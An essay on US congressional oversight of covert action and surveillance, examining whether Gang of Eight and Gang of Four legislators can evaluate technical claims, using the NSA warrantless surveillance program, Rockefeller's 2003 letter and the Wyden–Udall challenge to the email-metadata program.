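# Whether Briefed Legislators Can Judge the Technical Claims Behind Secret Government Action

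## How a few legislators are told about secret action

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance programme that officials had described to him. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to fully evaluate it, as CBS News reported in *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*.

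Governments that act in secret sometimes tell only a handful of legislators, referred to here as the notified group. Much of what these legislators hear consists of technical claims, which are statements whose truth depends on how a technology works or performs. For example, an official may tell them that a surveillance system gathers only certain records, that a cyber weapon will disable one network without affecting neighbouring ones, or that an AI model has become dangerous. The United States has written much of its process for notifying legislators into statute, so the rules are public even though the briefings are not.

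### Findings and ordinary notice

A covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the US government's role stays hidden. Before an agency may carry one out, the president must make a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* also requires the finding to name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether the plan involves outside parties. The finding may not approve something already done, except that in an emergency the president has 48 hours to put the decision into a formal finding, and it may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. These rules do not require the president to explain how the chosen method works or how likely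 it is to succeed, so a finding that authorises sabotage by software could meet every condition without describing the software.

The president ordinarily reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. A briefing follows. *The Agency and the Hill*, L. Britt Snider's history of the CIA's dealings with Congress, which the agency published in 2008, describes the routine that CIA director Stansfield Turner worked out with the new committees in the late 1970s. The director presented the programme to the full committee, with officials from the State Department or the Pentagon there to answer questions. Members could then raise concerns with the director or the president, but they could not stop the programme.

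The full committees have some means of checking what they hear. Agencies must give either committee any material on a covert action that it requests for its work, subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive secrets. The committees also have staff. *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill of that name, reprints Senate rules under which the committee may show classified information to employees who have sworn to follow its security rules and who hold a suitable clearance. The same rule covers the committee's contractors, so an outside engineer could qualify on the same terms as a staff lawyer.

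### The Gang of Eight

The narrower form of notice grew out of dissatisfaction with two earlier practices, telling too many people and telling nobody. From 1974, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment required the president to give "timely" notice of covert actions to several congressional committees, a number that reached eight after the two intelligence committees were created. But a former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, cited by Snider, remembered oral and often cursory briefings for the chairman, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) and one or two aides, none of whom could tell the rest of the committee anything.

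In early 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis, President Jimmy Carter's administration ran two operations to bring out Americans trapped in Tehran, and told no committee about either until it was over. Most members of the intelligence committees accepted its reasons for not telling them sooner. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw a lack of trust, and he suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know. In May the committee adopted an amendment from Senator Daniel Inouye that was roughly what Bayh had suggested.

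The amendment created what people now call the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. A president may restrict a finding to these eight, plus any other congressional leaders the president chooses, after determining that the restriction is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute sets no other test, and the president decides whether this one is met. In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to Nicaraguan rebels, House and Senate negotiators tried to tighten the test by writing that the procedure was for cases of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 study by Congress's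 research arm, the Congressional Research Service, points out that this language appears only in the negotiators' explanatory report and not in the law.

The Senate committee's 1980 report explained why these eight were chosen. Limited notice would preserve secrecy and let the president consult in advance with the leaders of Congress and with the chairmen and ranking members, "who have special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters". The committee expected this to ensure strong oversight and to "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". It added that consultation did not mean approval.

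"Expertise" in that sentence means expertise in intelligence, which a senator acquires by sitting on the committee for years and learning what the agencies do, what they have promised before and where they have gone wrong. The committee did not suggest that its leaders had technical skills, such as the ability to read a network diagram. The phrase most naturally refers to only four of the eight, the committee leaders. The other four belong to the group because they lead their parties.

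Congress revised the procedure in 2010. Presidents already had to state their reasons for restricting access to a finding, and they now have to do so in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to every member of both intelligence committees or submit a new statement of why access has to stay limited. Each new statement starts another 180-day period, and the law sets no limit on renewals. Under the U.S. Code, the new statement goes only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service's 2013 study describes it as going to all committee members. The other committee members are told that a restricted finding exists and receive a "general description" of it, which may be as limited as the reasons for secrecy require.

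The 2010 law also requires written notice of significant changes to a covert action already under way. To decide which changes are significant, the president must consider matters such as the risk to life, the money involved and any expansion of authority for research, development or operations. The eight now get more in writing than they did, but the written reasons justify the secrecy and need not cover whether the technology does what officials claim.

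### The Gang of Four

The rules on covert action mostly don't cover surveillance, because the legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Agencies must still keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about collection programmes, but officials have long briefed only the chair and senior minority member of each committee on the most sensitive ones. This group is known as the Gang of Four or Four Corners.

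The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, also from 2013, found no basis in statute or in either intelligence committee's rules for briefing only the committees' leaders. The practice is older than the committees, and their leaders have generally gone along with it. The briefings are usually oral. They do not involve a presidential finding, so the written reasons and 180-day review that Congress requires for restricted covert action findings do not apply to them.

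The two names do not always match practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), presidents also use Gang of Eight notices for some especially sensitive activities that are not covert action. Rockefeller's letter was about a collection programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic eavesdropping service. Party leaders as well as committee leaders received briefings on that programme at various times.

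### Inside a restricted briefing

Public knowledge of what happens in these briefings is incomplete, partly by design. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Committee Blocks Former Staffer From Talking To Press About Oversight Process* reports that in 2013 the committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from giving a reporter unclassified information about how it functions. A companion note, *secrecy much*, adds that the ban covered subjects such as what members may ask. Most of the evidence therefore comes from members who wanted to complain or to defend their record.

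The executive branch provides the speakers at these briefings and, by most accounts, sets the terms. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the committees to write their own procedures for restricted notices, but the Congressional Research Service found none in the committees' rules. According to members who took part, the procedures that did exist seemed to be there because the executive branch insisted on them.

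Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or even discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the same committee, reportedly said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings during the Bush years, which left the committee "at a huge disadvantage". Rockefeller had similarly complained of his "inability to consult staff or counsel on my own", in a passage that Media Matters (2006) reprinted. All three were Democrats describing a Republican administration, which is some reason for caution, but they agree closely on the conditions.

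The conditions of these briefings have varied, though. In March 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved the supply of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghan resistance. Snider recounts that two days later CIA director William Casey briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees and their staff directors. The staff directors did not necessarily know anything about missiles, but the leaders were already familiar with the question because both committees had spent the previous year considering it.

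The chair of each intelligence committee receives a signed copy of a covert action finding even when access is restricted. Members of the Gang of Four may receive nothing in writing.

The ban on talking to colleagues is less clear than Harman's letter suggests. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute stops committee leaders from sharing what they have heard with their committees' members. Bayh recalled keeping a couple of matters between himself and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, and taking a couple of others to the full committee. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill on the Senate floor, said that the eight leaders would decide when to inform the committees. No statute appears to set out how staff get access to a restricted briefing, and a clearance is not enough if the information is in a compartment, a restricted category that also requires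 specific permission.

A member who leaves the briefing unconvinced has a few options, none of them strong:

- The member can object, to the officials or to the president. Representative Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, had no patience with colleagues who said they had been powerless ("This is nuts"). By his account he complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed.
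- The member can go after the money. The CIA generally starts a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, and the Gang of Eight could press the committees not to refill it. To do that they would first have to tell the committees about the action.
- The member can ask for more information, but the legal duty to hand over documents is owed to the committee. A lone member of the notified group has no such right under the covert action statute.
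- The member cannot lawfully go public alone. Under the Senate's 1976 rules the intelligence committee may vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects in writing, the committee can refer the dispute to the full Senate.

The committees cannot veto covert action; Senator Howard Baker had the 1980 law say explicitly that it does not need their approval. Inouye saw that, without a veto, members' concerns would have little practical effect unless they heard about a programme "before irrevocable actions are taken".

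### What there is to judge

The technical claims officials make in these briefings are of three kinds. The first concerns how a system works, such as which records a surveillance tool gathers or which flaw in a program lets an intruder in. Someone who can consult the design documents and the engineers who built the system can settle most of these questions.

Claims about how well a system works need a different sort of evidence, namely trials or records of performance. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson became convinced that the Afghan resistance needed a rapid-fire anti-aircraft gun, the Oerlikon. The CIA at first replied that the gun was too difficult to transport and maintain in Afghan conditions. Both sides could have agreed on every detail of the gun's mechanism and still disagreed about that. (Wilson got the money, and the agency went along.)

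The third kind of claim is about the threat the system is meant to counter, such as what an enemy is planning, what its weapons can do, or how much damage an AI model could cause in the wrong hands. An adversary or a private company often holds the evidence, or it comes from the sources an agency guards most closely. The three kinds of claim are easy to confuse. A clear and accurate account of how a programme works can make a listener too ready to believe that it works well, or that the danger is as great as the briefer says.

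To judge a technical claim, a member has to understand it well enough to say what would make it false, and notice what the briefing leaves out. Noticing omissions is harder, because a briefing can be accurate but incomplete. Former senator Bob Graham, a leader of the Senate intelligence committee after the September 2001 attacks, recalled hearing about changes to international electronic surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical". He did not remember anyone mentioning a programme that spied on people inside the United States.

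The next step is to test the claim against evidence that the briefer did not select. The Senate committee did this in the summer of 1984, when some members suspected that weapons for the Afghan resistance were disappearing on the way. A staff member went to Pakistan and traced the supply line, despite strenuous objections from CIA officers. This required a staff member who knew about the programme and could travel, so a member of the Gang of Eight who may not tell any staff cannot send someone to check in the same way.

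Last, the member has to decide whether to support the action, oppose it or ask for more information, given whatever doubt remains. A member can skip straight to this step by trusting the briefer, and may still be right.

There are roughly four views on whether notified legislators can do all this. One is that they cannot judge technical claims, because they lack the training and the briefing rules exclude the people who have it. Another is that they can judge well enough, since an experienced politician can question witnesses and spot a weak case without being an engineer. A third is that expertise matters little, because members gain little from probing and officials can withhold the important facts. The fourth is that legislators could judge the claims if they had cleared technical advisers, meaning engineers or scientists with security clearances who work for the legislature and not for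 the agency.

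## The view that briefed legislators cannot judge technical claims

The best evidence for this view comes from the programme that Rockefeller wrote to Cheney about in 2003. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily requires. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days until it lapsed in early 2007.

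People who hold this view argue that legislators without technical training, however intelligent, cannot judge the claims they hear in a restricted briefing, because they have no time to learn the subject and nobody else to ask about it. So, they say, these legislators can only trust the briefer, whose claims they are supposed to be judging.

### What the programme collected

After *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, officials confirmed one part of it, the interception of international calls and emails in which one party was a suspected member or ally of al-Qaeda. A leaked working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, lists four kinds of collection: the content of telephone calls, the content of internet messages, telephone metadata and internet metadata. Metadata includes the numbers or addresses, time and duration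 of a communication, but not what anyone said or wrote.

A legislator with no technical background could follow the content side of the programme and form a view on it. Analysts picked a phone number or email address that they linked to terrorism, and the NSA intercepted communications to and from it. They picked about 37,700 over the life of the programme, 92 per cent of them foreign.

Metadata was harder to judge. Two telephone companies sent the NSA hourly or daily batches of records of all the calls on their long-distance and international networks. Analysts used these for "contact chaining", in which they started from a suspect's number, listed every number in contact with it (one "hop"), and then listed every number in contact with those (two hops). They typically stopped there. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, two hops would cover about 10,000 numbers.

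A member who was accurately told that the NSA was examining the contacts of suspected terrorists might have pictured a few dozen people. To understand the scale, the member would have to know how fast the number of people grows as analysts move from one person's contacts to the next. The member would also have to realise that analysts can only follow these links through records they already hold, so the NSA needed the records of a great many people whom nobody suspected of anything.

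The legality of the NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata depended partly on the point between the cable and the analyst's screen at which the agency "acquired" a communication. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's leaders, lawyers and inspector general all reasoned that this happened only when someone selected the communication for analysis. On that reading, the NSA could take in metadata in bulk and still say it had acquired only a small part. Justice Department lawyers concluded in March 2004 that the law prohibited the bulk collection, and Bush withdrew his authority for it that month, although a court order restored most of that authority in July.

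The assurance that the NSA intercepted only international communications also depended on engineering. The Offices of Inspectors General (2009) recorded in a declassified annex to their joint review that the system was built to pick up communications with one foreign end but inadvertently collected some domestic ones. A member could not have worked out from an accurate description of the design how often the filter failed.

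### Who heard about it

White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gave the first congressional briefing on the President's Surveillance Program on 25 October 2001. They briefed Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss from the House and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate, who were then the Gang of Four. The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) counts about 49 briefings to members and staff by January 2007. Only 17 took place in the four years before the press disclosed the program, and the other 32 or so in the 13 months after.

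No member attended all 17 briefings. The inspectors general's timeline, which covers only documented events, lists Rockefeller's first briefing in January 2003 and his second on 17 July, the day he wrote his letter. He attended three more before the newspaper story. The NSA cleared 3,033 people for the programme, of whom 1,936 worked at the NSA and 60 in Congress.

Hayden led most of the early briefings, sometimes with NSA specialists. He had been the technical adviser when the vice president's counsel drafted the first authorisation, so members were hearing about the programme from one of its designers. He told the NSA Office of the Inspector General that he did not just "flip through slides", that briefings lasted as long as members wanted, and that no member ever told him to stop the programme. Even if all of this is true, it does not show that members judged the programme sound, because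 a member who cannot tell whether anything is wrong has little basis for telling the NSA's director to stop.

Committee staff and counsel do not appear in the timeline until March 2006, and written evidence from anyone other than the programme's managers arrived later. The NSA's inspector general began reporting on the programme in February 2003, five months before Rockefeller's letter, but these reports did not start to reach the Senate committee until May 2006 or the House committee until January 2008. One of them, from November 2005, called the process for starting and stopping interception "inherently fragile" because it relied on emails that no automated system tracked. It listed numbers that the NSA had been slow to drop and one that it had monitored because of a typing error. A member with no engineering background could have understood that report and asked good questions about it.

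### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005 (UPI 2005), while Bush was publicly defending the programme. *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (emptywheel 2008), a post on a national security blog, reproduces the letter's full text, which is short and contains an argument in several steps.

Rockefeller says the activities raise "profound oversight issues". His lack of training would matter less if the security restrictions let him consult staff or counsel. He also lacks information and has no "independent legal or technical expertise" to draw on, so he cannot check what the officials told him. He concludes that he cannot endorse the activities because he cannot evaluate them.

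He had reason to spell out that last step, because officials tend to treat a briefing as a form of consent. After the disclosure, Bush and his senior advisers suggested that the briefings had amounted to full vetting, according to CBS News. Hayden cited the support of members he had briefed as one reason for continuing in March 2004 without the attorney general's signature.

Rockefeller's protest was mild. He did not say that the programme was illegal or ineffective, or ask Cheney to end it. He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the claim of lingering concerns.

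One passage in Rockefeller's letter fits less well with the idea that he did not understand the briefing. He wrote that it had reminded him of "John Poindexter's TIA project", or Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research effort to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, which the Senate was then moving to stop. The comparison was a good one, since two of the NSA programme's four kinds of collection involved gathering records in bulk. The letter does not show whether he noticed the resemblance himself or officials pointed it out. Either way, a listener without technical training had identified a feature that made the programme unusual. He still could not find out how closely the two resembled each other, because he would have needed figures and someone to interpret them.

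### What other members understood

Harman also attended the January and July 2003 briefings. In a 2008 account quoted by emptywheel, she recalled learning about an effort to track al-Qaeda's communications through access points in the US telephone and internet network. Officials told her that the programme was legal and that the most senior people in the Justice Department fully reviewed its legality every 45 to 60 days. She mentioned no concern about data mining.

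The assurance about legal review was much weaker than it sounded. The Offices of Inspectors General found that until May 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer with access to the programme in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises on whether executive action is legal. The head of the office did not know what Yoo was working on.

Harman wrote that nobody told her the administration was bypassing FISA, "nor did it occur to me". The day after the newspaper story, once the president had publicly confirmed the programme, she felt free to telephone a former CIA general counsel, who gave her the first inkling of the bypass. Harman was a lawyer herself, but in almost three years of briefings she had not noticed the legal problem that a conversation with a specialist and the newly public facts revealed in a day.

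Others complained more about what officials had left out. Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the Senate, said he never heard key details about the programme's scope. His successor, Harry Reid, said much the same of the single briefing he received. Pelosi raised concerns at the time, including in a classified letter, according to her spokeswoman. All of them were Democrats, and these accounts came after the programme had become a scandal, when they had reason to play down what they had known.

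Hayden disagreed with them. In an interview quoted in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*, he said he had made a point of conveying the programme's scope in every briefing ("this is bigger than a bread box").

If Hayden's account is right, it is some of the best evidence that legislators cannot judge technical claims. Graham chaired the Senate committee for the programme's first 15 months and remembered only "fairly mechanical" changes. On Hayden's account, Graham had heard a description of a very large domestic collection system and had not recognised it as one. But if Graham, Daschle and Reid are right, officials left out the important facts, and an engineer given the same briefings might have done little better.

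### Twenty questions

In 2013, after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, Justin Amash, a Republican representative from Michigan, described a related difficulty with classified briefings open to ordinary House members. Amash was not in the notified group. The briefings he described had a larger audience, but officials still decided what to volunteer.

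PJ Media's *FLASHBACK* (2014) quotes him calling these briefings "a game of twenty questions". If a member used the wrong pronoun or asked about the wrong agency, officials said no such thing was happening and did not say what was. He described a colleague who reworded the same question from one briefing to the next. According to the transcript at emptywheel (2013), the colleague found the right wording on the third or fourth attempt, and the officials replied, "Oh, you caught us."

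In remarks quoted by the Benton Institute, Amash said members did not know what to ask because they did not know "what the baseline is". They could only guess, and his examples in The Hill's *Rep. Amash* included asking whether the government had a moon base or a talking bear.

According to IVN (2013), the House Intelligence Committee responded that its chairman had invited every member to classified briefings where they could ask questions. That response addresses access, but Amash's complaint was that being allowed to ask questions is of little use to someone who does not know what there is to ask about.

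An exchange about the NSA programme shows how this can happen. In February 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had outlined "what the President has authorized, and that is all that he has authorized". Three weeks later he explained in a letter to the committee, since released to the privacy group EPIC (2019), that he had been speaking only about the publicly confirmed interceptions. The same presidential authorisation also covered the bulk collection of telephone metadata. A senator who had never heard of that collection had no reason to notice how narrow the answer was. HuffPost reports that the Justice Department's inspector general later found that testimony Gonzales gave in 2007 had misled "those who were not knowledgeable about the program", although he had not intended it to.

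Technical training helps with some of this. An engineer who hears that the NSA is tapping a cable will ask what else travels along it, and what happens to the traffic that nobody selects. Someone who knows how call records work will ask how the agency finds a suspect's contacts without holding everybody's records. They can ask these questions without already knowing the secret, because they know how such systems have to work. But nobody could have learned from technical training which agency was responsible, or that Gonzales's answer covered only part of the authorisation.

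### Information funnels

In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008), the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser describes "information funnels", arrangements that channel secrets from the executive branch to a small subset of Congress. This compromise limits how many people know a secret while preserving some outside check. Kitrosser wants to improve the funnels rather than abolish them.

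Her term helps explain Rockefeller's position. Each narrowing of the funnel, from Congress to the committees and then to their leaders, excludes people who might understand the information as well as people who might leak it. The few who are briefed may include no one who can interpret what they are told.

Kathleen Clark, also a legal scholar, used this programme as a case study in *The Architecture of Accountability* (2010). The inspectors general found that access was restricted elsewhere in government as well as in Congress. The NSA's own inspector general had no access until August 2002, and the presiding judge was the only member of the FISA court with access before January 2006. Most NSA staff working on the programme could not read the authorisation they were carrying out, and the agency's inspector general partly blamed this for two early violations of it. These people had plenty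 of technical or legal training, but secrecy degraded their judgement too, which suggests that Rockefeller's trouble was not peculiar to politicians.

### Which handicap mattered

Rockefeller's letter is therefore weaker evidence for the general view than it first looks. He had no technical training, no legal training, no staff, too little information and no independent source, so his failure to evaluate the programme does not show which of these he most needed. He might have managed without training if he could have sent a cleared engineer to the NSA for a week. Even an engineer in his position might have learned nothing useful from what he was told.

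Arlen Specter, a Republican, had belonged to the Gang of Eight in the 1990s. In a June 2006 letter to Cheney, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), he wrote that "even that group gets very little information". He did not mention the group having any difficulty understanding the information it received.

After Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003, two other lawyers there, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, gained access to the programme and reviewed his legal opinions. By March 2004 they and Deputy Attorney General James Comey had concluded that the opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. None of the three was an engineer, but they had the documents, several months, briefings at the NSA and one another to argue with. This is fairly strong evidence that people without technical training can catch a factual misdescription of a technical programme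 when they do not face the other handicaps of briefed legislators. But their task was easier than Rockefeller's in one respect, because they could compare a written opinion with the NSA's account of its activities and did not have to find out whether that account was correct.

In other cases the handicaps are hard to separate. In January 2014, according to emptywheel, several House members met with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to have him explain what the NSA was doing. They plainly wanted an expert, but Schneier had also seen the Snowden documents, and he said the members came to him because the NSA had not been forthcoming. An equally good cryptographer who had not seen the documents could have told them much less.

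Better evidence would come from cases that differ in only one respect. Comparing a technically trained member with untrained colleagues who attended the same restricted briefings under the same rules would show what training adds. The nearest example is Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey. A timeline from the Offices of Inspectors General lists him at NSA briefings in March and April 2006. But by then committee lawyers were in the room and the press had told everyone what to look for, and the timeline records who attended but not what they asked. Measuring what advisers add would require comparing untrained members who heard the same briefing with and without a cleared engineer beside them.

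The briefing materials would allow a more direct test. For each claim that later proved false or incomplete, an engineer could read exactly what members heard and judge whether any of it should have raised doubts. An error the engineer could spot from the briefing alone would count as a failure of expertise. To catch any other error, members would have needed documents or access to the system, and a technical education would not have been a substitute.

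## The view that legislators can judge well enough without technical training

Pat Roberts attended many of the same briefings as Rockefeller and did not believe his colleague had been powerless. The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* reprints in full the statement Roberts made soon after Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005. Roberts wrote that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". People who share his view think a briefed legislator needs political experience and a willingness to ask questions, and can rely on engineers for the technical details.

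Roberts said Rockefeller could have taken his concerns to Roberts or to other members who knew about the programme, objected to Cheney during a briefing, or pursued legislation. Roberts remembered no objection at the briefings they attended together, but he recalled Rockefeller telling Cheney "on many occasions" that he supported the programme, most recently two weeks before. According to The Washington Times, Rockefeller replied that the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress fully, and that it had not.

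If Roberts's memory is right, Rockefeller is a less credible witness. But Rockefeller complained that he could not judge the programme, and he needed to do that before he could decide whether to object or legislate. Talking to other briefed members might have helped him a little, but they had heard the same officials describe the same programme.

In February 2006 Rockefeller did use one of the powers available to a senator, asking the committee to investigate the programme, which was by then public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senator Roberts Issues Statement on Terrorist Surveillance* (2006) records that Roberts called an investigation "currently unwarranted". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he also blocked a vote on the proposal until 7 March to leave time for an agreement with the administration about the committee's role. What a vice chairman could do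 evidently depended a good deal on the chairman.

### What the briefers remember

The best testimony for this view from an official is Hayden's account of unhurried briefings in which no one called for the programme to stop. In April 2005, before the programme became public, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had "tried to be completely open" with the committee. FAS later compared this testimony with the newspaper disclosures. Most of the committee's senators had never heard of the programme, so they could not have asked him about it.

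Cheney put more weight on members' agreement than on their freedom to ask questions. In The White House's *Interview of the Vice President by Chris Wallace, FOX News* (2008), he said he had presided over repeated briefings for the committees' leaders in his office. When a dispute arose over the programme in 2004, he brought in the party leaders as well, told them how it worked and what it had achieved, and asked whether it should continue. He said they were "unanimous" that it should.

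### The meeting of 10 March 2004

The dispute was with the Justice Department. Comey, standing in for the hospitalised attorney general, would not certify that the programme was lawful, and the president's authorisation was about to expire. That afternoon Cheney, Hayden, Gonzales (then White House counsel) and other officials met the Gang of Eight in the Situation Room, with nobody from the Justice Department present.

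Much of what is known about the meeting comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008), an inquiry into how Gonzales had stored his notes of it. Gonzales told the investigators that officials explained Comey's position and described some of the programme's operational details. An NSA official remembered handouts. After the meeting, President Bush asked Gonzales to make a record of it, and within a few days he wrote one in a spiral notebook, nearly all of it in one sitting. Gonzales said he meant to record the congressional leaders' reactions.

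In July 2007 Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the "consensus in the room" had been to continue the programme "at least for now", despite Comey's objections. In his interview the next year, Cheney said the leaders had called it "absolutely essential" and had advised against asking Congress for new legislation, because a public debate would show the enemy how the United States was intercepting its communications.

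Three of the eight, Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle, disputed Gonzales's testimony, and Rockefeller called it "untruthful", according to The New York Sun's *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program*. *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Pelosi's office, adds that all three said they had told Cheney at the meeting that there was no consensus. But another of the eight, speaking anonymously in a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Is This Why Congress Folded on FISA* (2008), backed Gonzales on both the consensus and the danger of legislating. Pelosi's spokesman said she did not dispute that most of those present had wanted to continue.

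Her concession is probably the best evidence of what happened, since making it did her no good. A majority seems to have supported the programme, but Cheney's claim that support was "unanimous" is hard to believe. He also misremembered who attended. He described a "Big 9" that included the House majority leader, but the inspector general lists only eight legislators, without the House majority leader. Gonzales wrote his notes soon after the meeting, which makes them more useful, but he wrote them at the request of a president who wanted the programme to continue.

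The participants later disagreed about what they had argued over. Gonzales testified that Comey's objection concerned "other intelligence activities", not the surveillance Bush had publicly confirmed. Harman answered that the programme "had different parts, but there was only one program". A memo from the national intelligence director's office, reported by CBS News, also described the meeting as a briefing on the surveillance programme.

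Even a unanimous vote would have shown only that eight politicians were willing to continue after one meeting, without hearing from the official who objected. But Pelosi's position gives some support to the view that legislators can judge without technical training. According to NBC News' *Memo refutes Gonzales' surveillance testimony*, her spokesman said she had opposed continuing without oversight from the Justice Department or the FISA court. She did not need to know how the NSA sorted its records to take that position. A member who cannot settle a technical claim can still refuse to support a programme until somebody else has checked it.

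### Political decisions and expert advice

This view rests on the idea that whether to accept a risk is a political decision. An engineer can estimate how many innocent people's records a system will gather, but has no special authority to say how many are too many. Generalists in other fields make such decisions on expert advice, as when a health minister approves a vaccine without being able to make one. The generalist has to question the experts about where the information came from, who disagrees, what the alternatives are and how confident everyone is.

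Hayden gave a good example of this in the Miller Center's *Interview with Michael V. Hayden* (2019), though the listener in it was a president. In 2007, when he was director of the CIA, the United States learned of a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria that looked like a nuclear reactor. Bush had to decide whether to bomb it. Hayden told him four things:

- The building was a nuclear reactor (high confidence).
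- North Korea and Syria had been cooperating on nuclear matters for ten years (high confidence).
- North Korea had built the reactor (medium confidence).
- The reactor was part of a nuclear weapons programme (low confidence).

He explained the last rating by saying that he could see no other use for a reactor of that type, but had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a warhead. Bush replied within two or three minutes. He said that his doctrine of striking first applied to imminent threats and that low confidence in a weapons programme did not amount to one, so the United States would deal with the reactor through diplomacy. Cheney then argued for acting. Bush did not need to know nuclear physics to see which of the four statements his decision depended on.

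The method works only if the experts report their doubts honestly and have judged them correctly. Hayden volunteered his doubts, and he had already asked outside specialists and government laboratories to examine the evidence. In the same interview he described how the intelligence agencies went wrong before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They had a great deal of evidence that Iraq possessed banned weapons, but all of it was circumstantial. Analysts had started from the hypothesis that the weapons existed and looked for evidence to support it. By asking who disagreed, a politician could have learned that two agencies doubted that some imported aluminium tubes were for nuclear weapons. Asking how confident the agencies were would have misled the politician, because most of them were confident and wrong.

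### The email-metadata programme

The best case for this view is a programme that grew out of the one Rockefeller wrote about. After the dispute of March 2004, the FISA court took over approving the NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata. The NSA could collect items such as the "to", "from" and "cc" lines of an email and its date and time, according to *Newly Declassified Documents Regarding the Now-Discontinued NSA Bulk Electronic Communications Metadata*, a government notice. It used them, as it did telephone records, for contact chaining.

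In briefing papers supplied in December 2009 and February 2011, officials told Congress that the programme was valuable. The papers also covered the bulk collection of telephone records. Common Dreams' *'Ad Hoc Transparency'* (2013) notes that the section of the Patriot Act behind the telephone programme was then up for renewal. Both papers described the two programmes as "unique in that they can produce intelligence not otherwise available to NSA". They called the programmes "a vital capability" in 2009 and "an important capability" in 2011.

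These were claims about how well a system worked, and the word "unique" suggested a way to test them. If the programme produced intelligence that the NSA could not get elsewhere, officials should have been able to give examples.

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, Democratic senators on the intelligence committee, had not trained as engineers. In the *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*, released by Wyden's office in July 2013, they said they had spent "a significant portion of 2011" pressing intelligence officials for evidence that the email records programme was effective. Officials "were unable" to provide it, and the programme ended that year. The senators concluded that the agencies had "significantly exaggerated" its effectiveness to Congress and the FISA court.

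The two senators did not publish their 2011 questions or describe what officials showed them, so the public has only their word that the evidence was inadequate. Their later questions about the telephone programme give a fair idea of their approach. Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) reported that in June 2013 they and other senators asked the director of national intelligence for specific cases in which the records had helped to stop a terrorist plot. When the NSA's director credited the programme with helping to stop "dozens" of attacks, the senators said that other methods appeared to have identified every plot he mentioned. Their statement, quoted in Techdirt's *Senators Wyden And Udall Say They've Seen No Evidence That NSA Surveillance*, said the key measure was whether the programme had provided anything "that couldn't be obtained through other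 methods".

Anyone can ask that question, and a good answer consists of cases and dates. The agency has to do the technical work of tracing a lead back to its source, and the senator has to notice when it has not done so. Later in 2013, an expert panel reviewing US surveillance for President Barack Obama found that the telephone programme "was not essential to preventing attacks". In *Wyden Statement on Report from the President's Review Group*, Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that he had been saying for two years that officials overstated the programme's effectiveness. On that question at least, a generalist had reached the panel's conclusion before the panel did.

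The NSA suspended the email programme in 2009 after breaking the court's rules, and did not resume it until the middle of 2010. When officials called it vital in December 2009, a member who knew about the suspension could also have asked the simple question of how the NSA was managing without it.

### Why it ended

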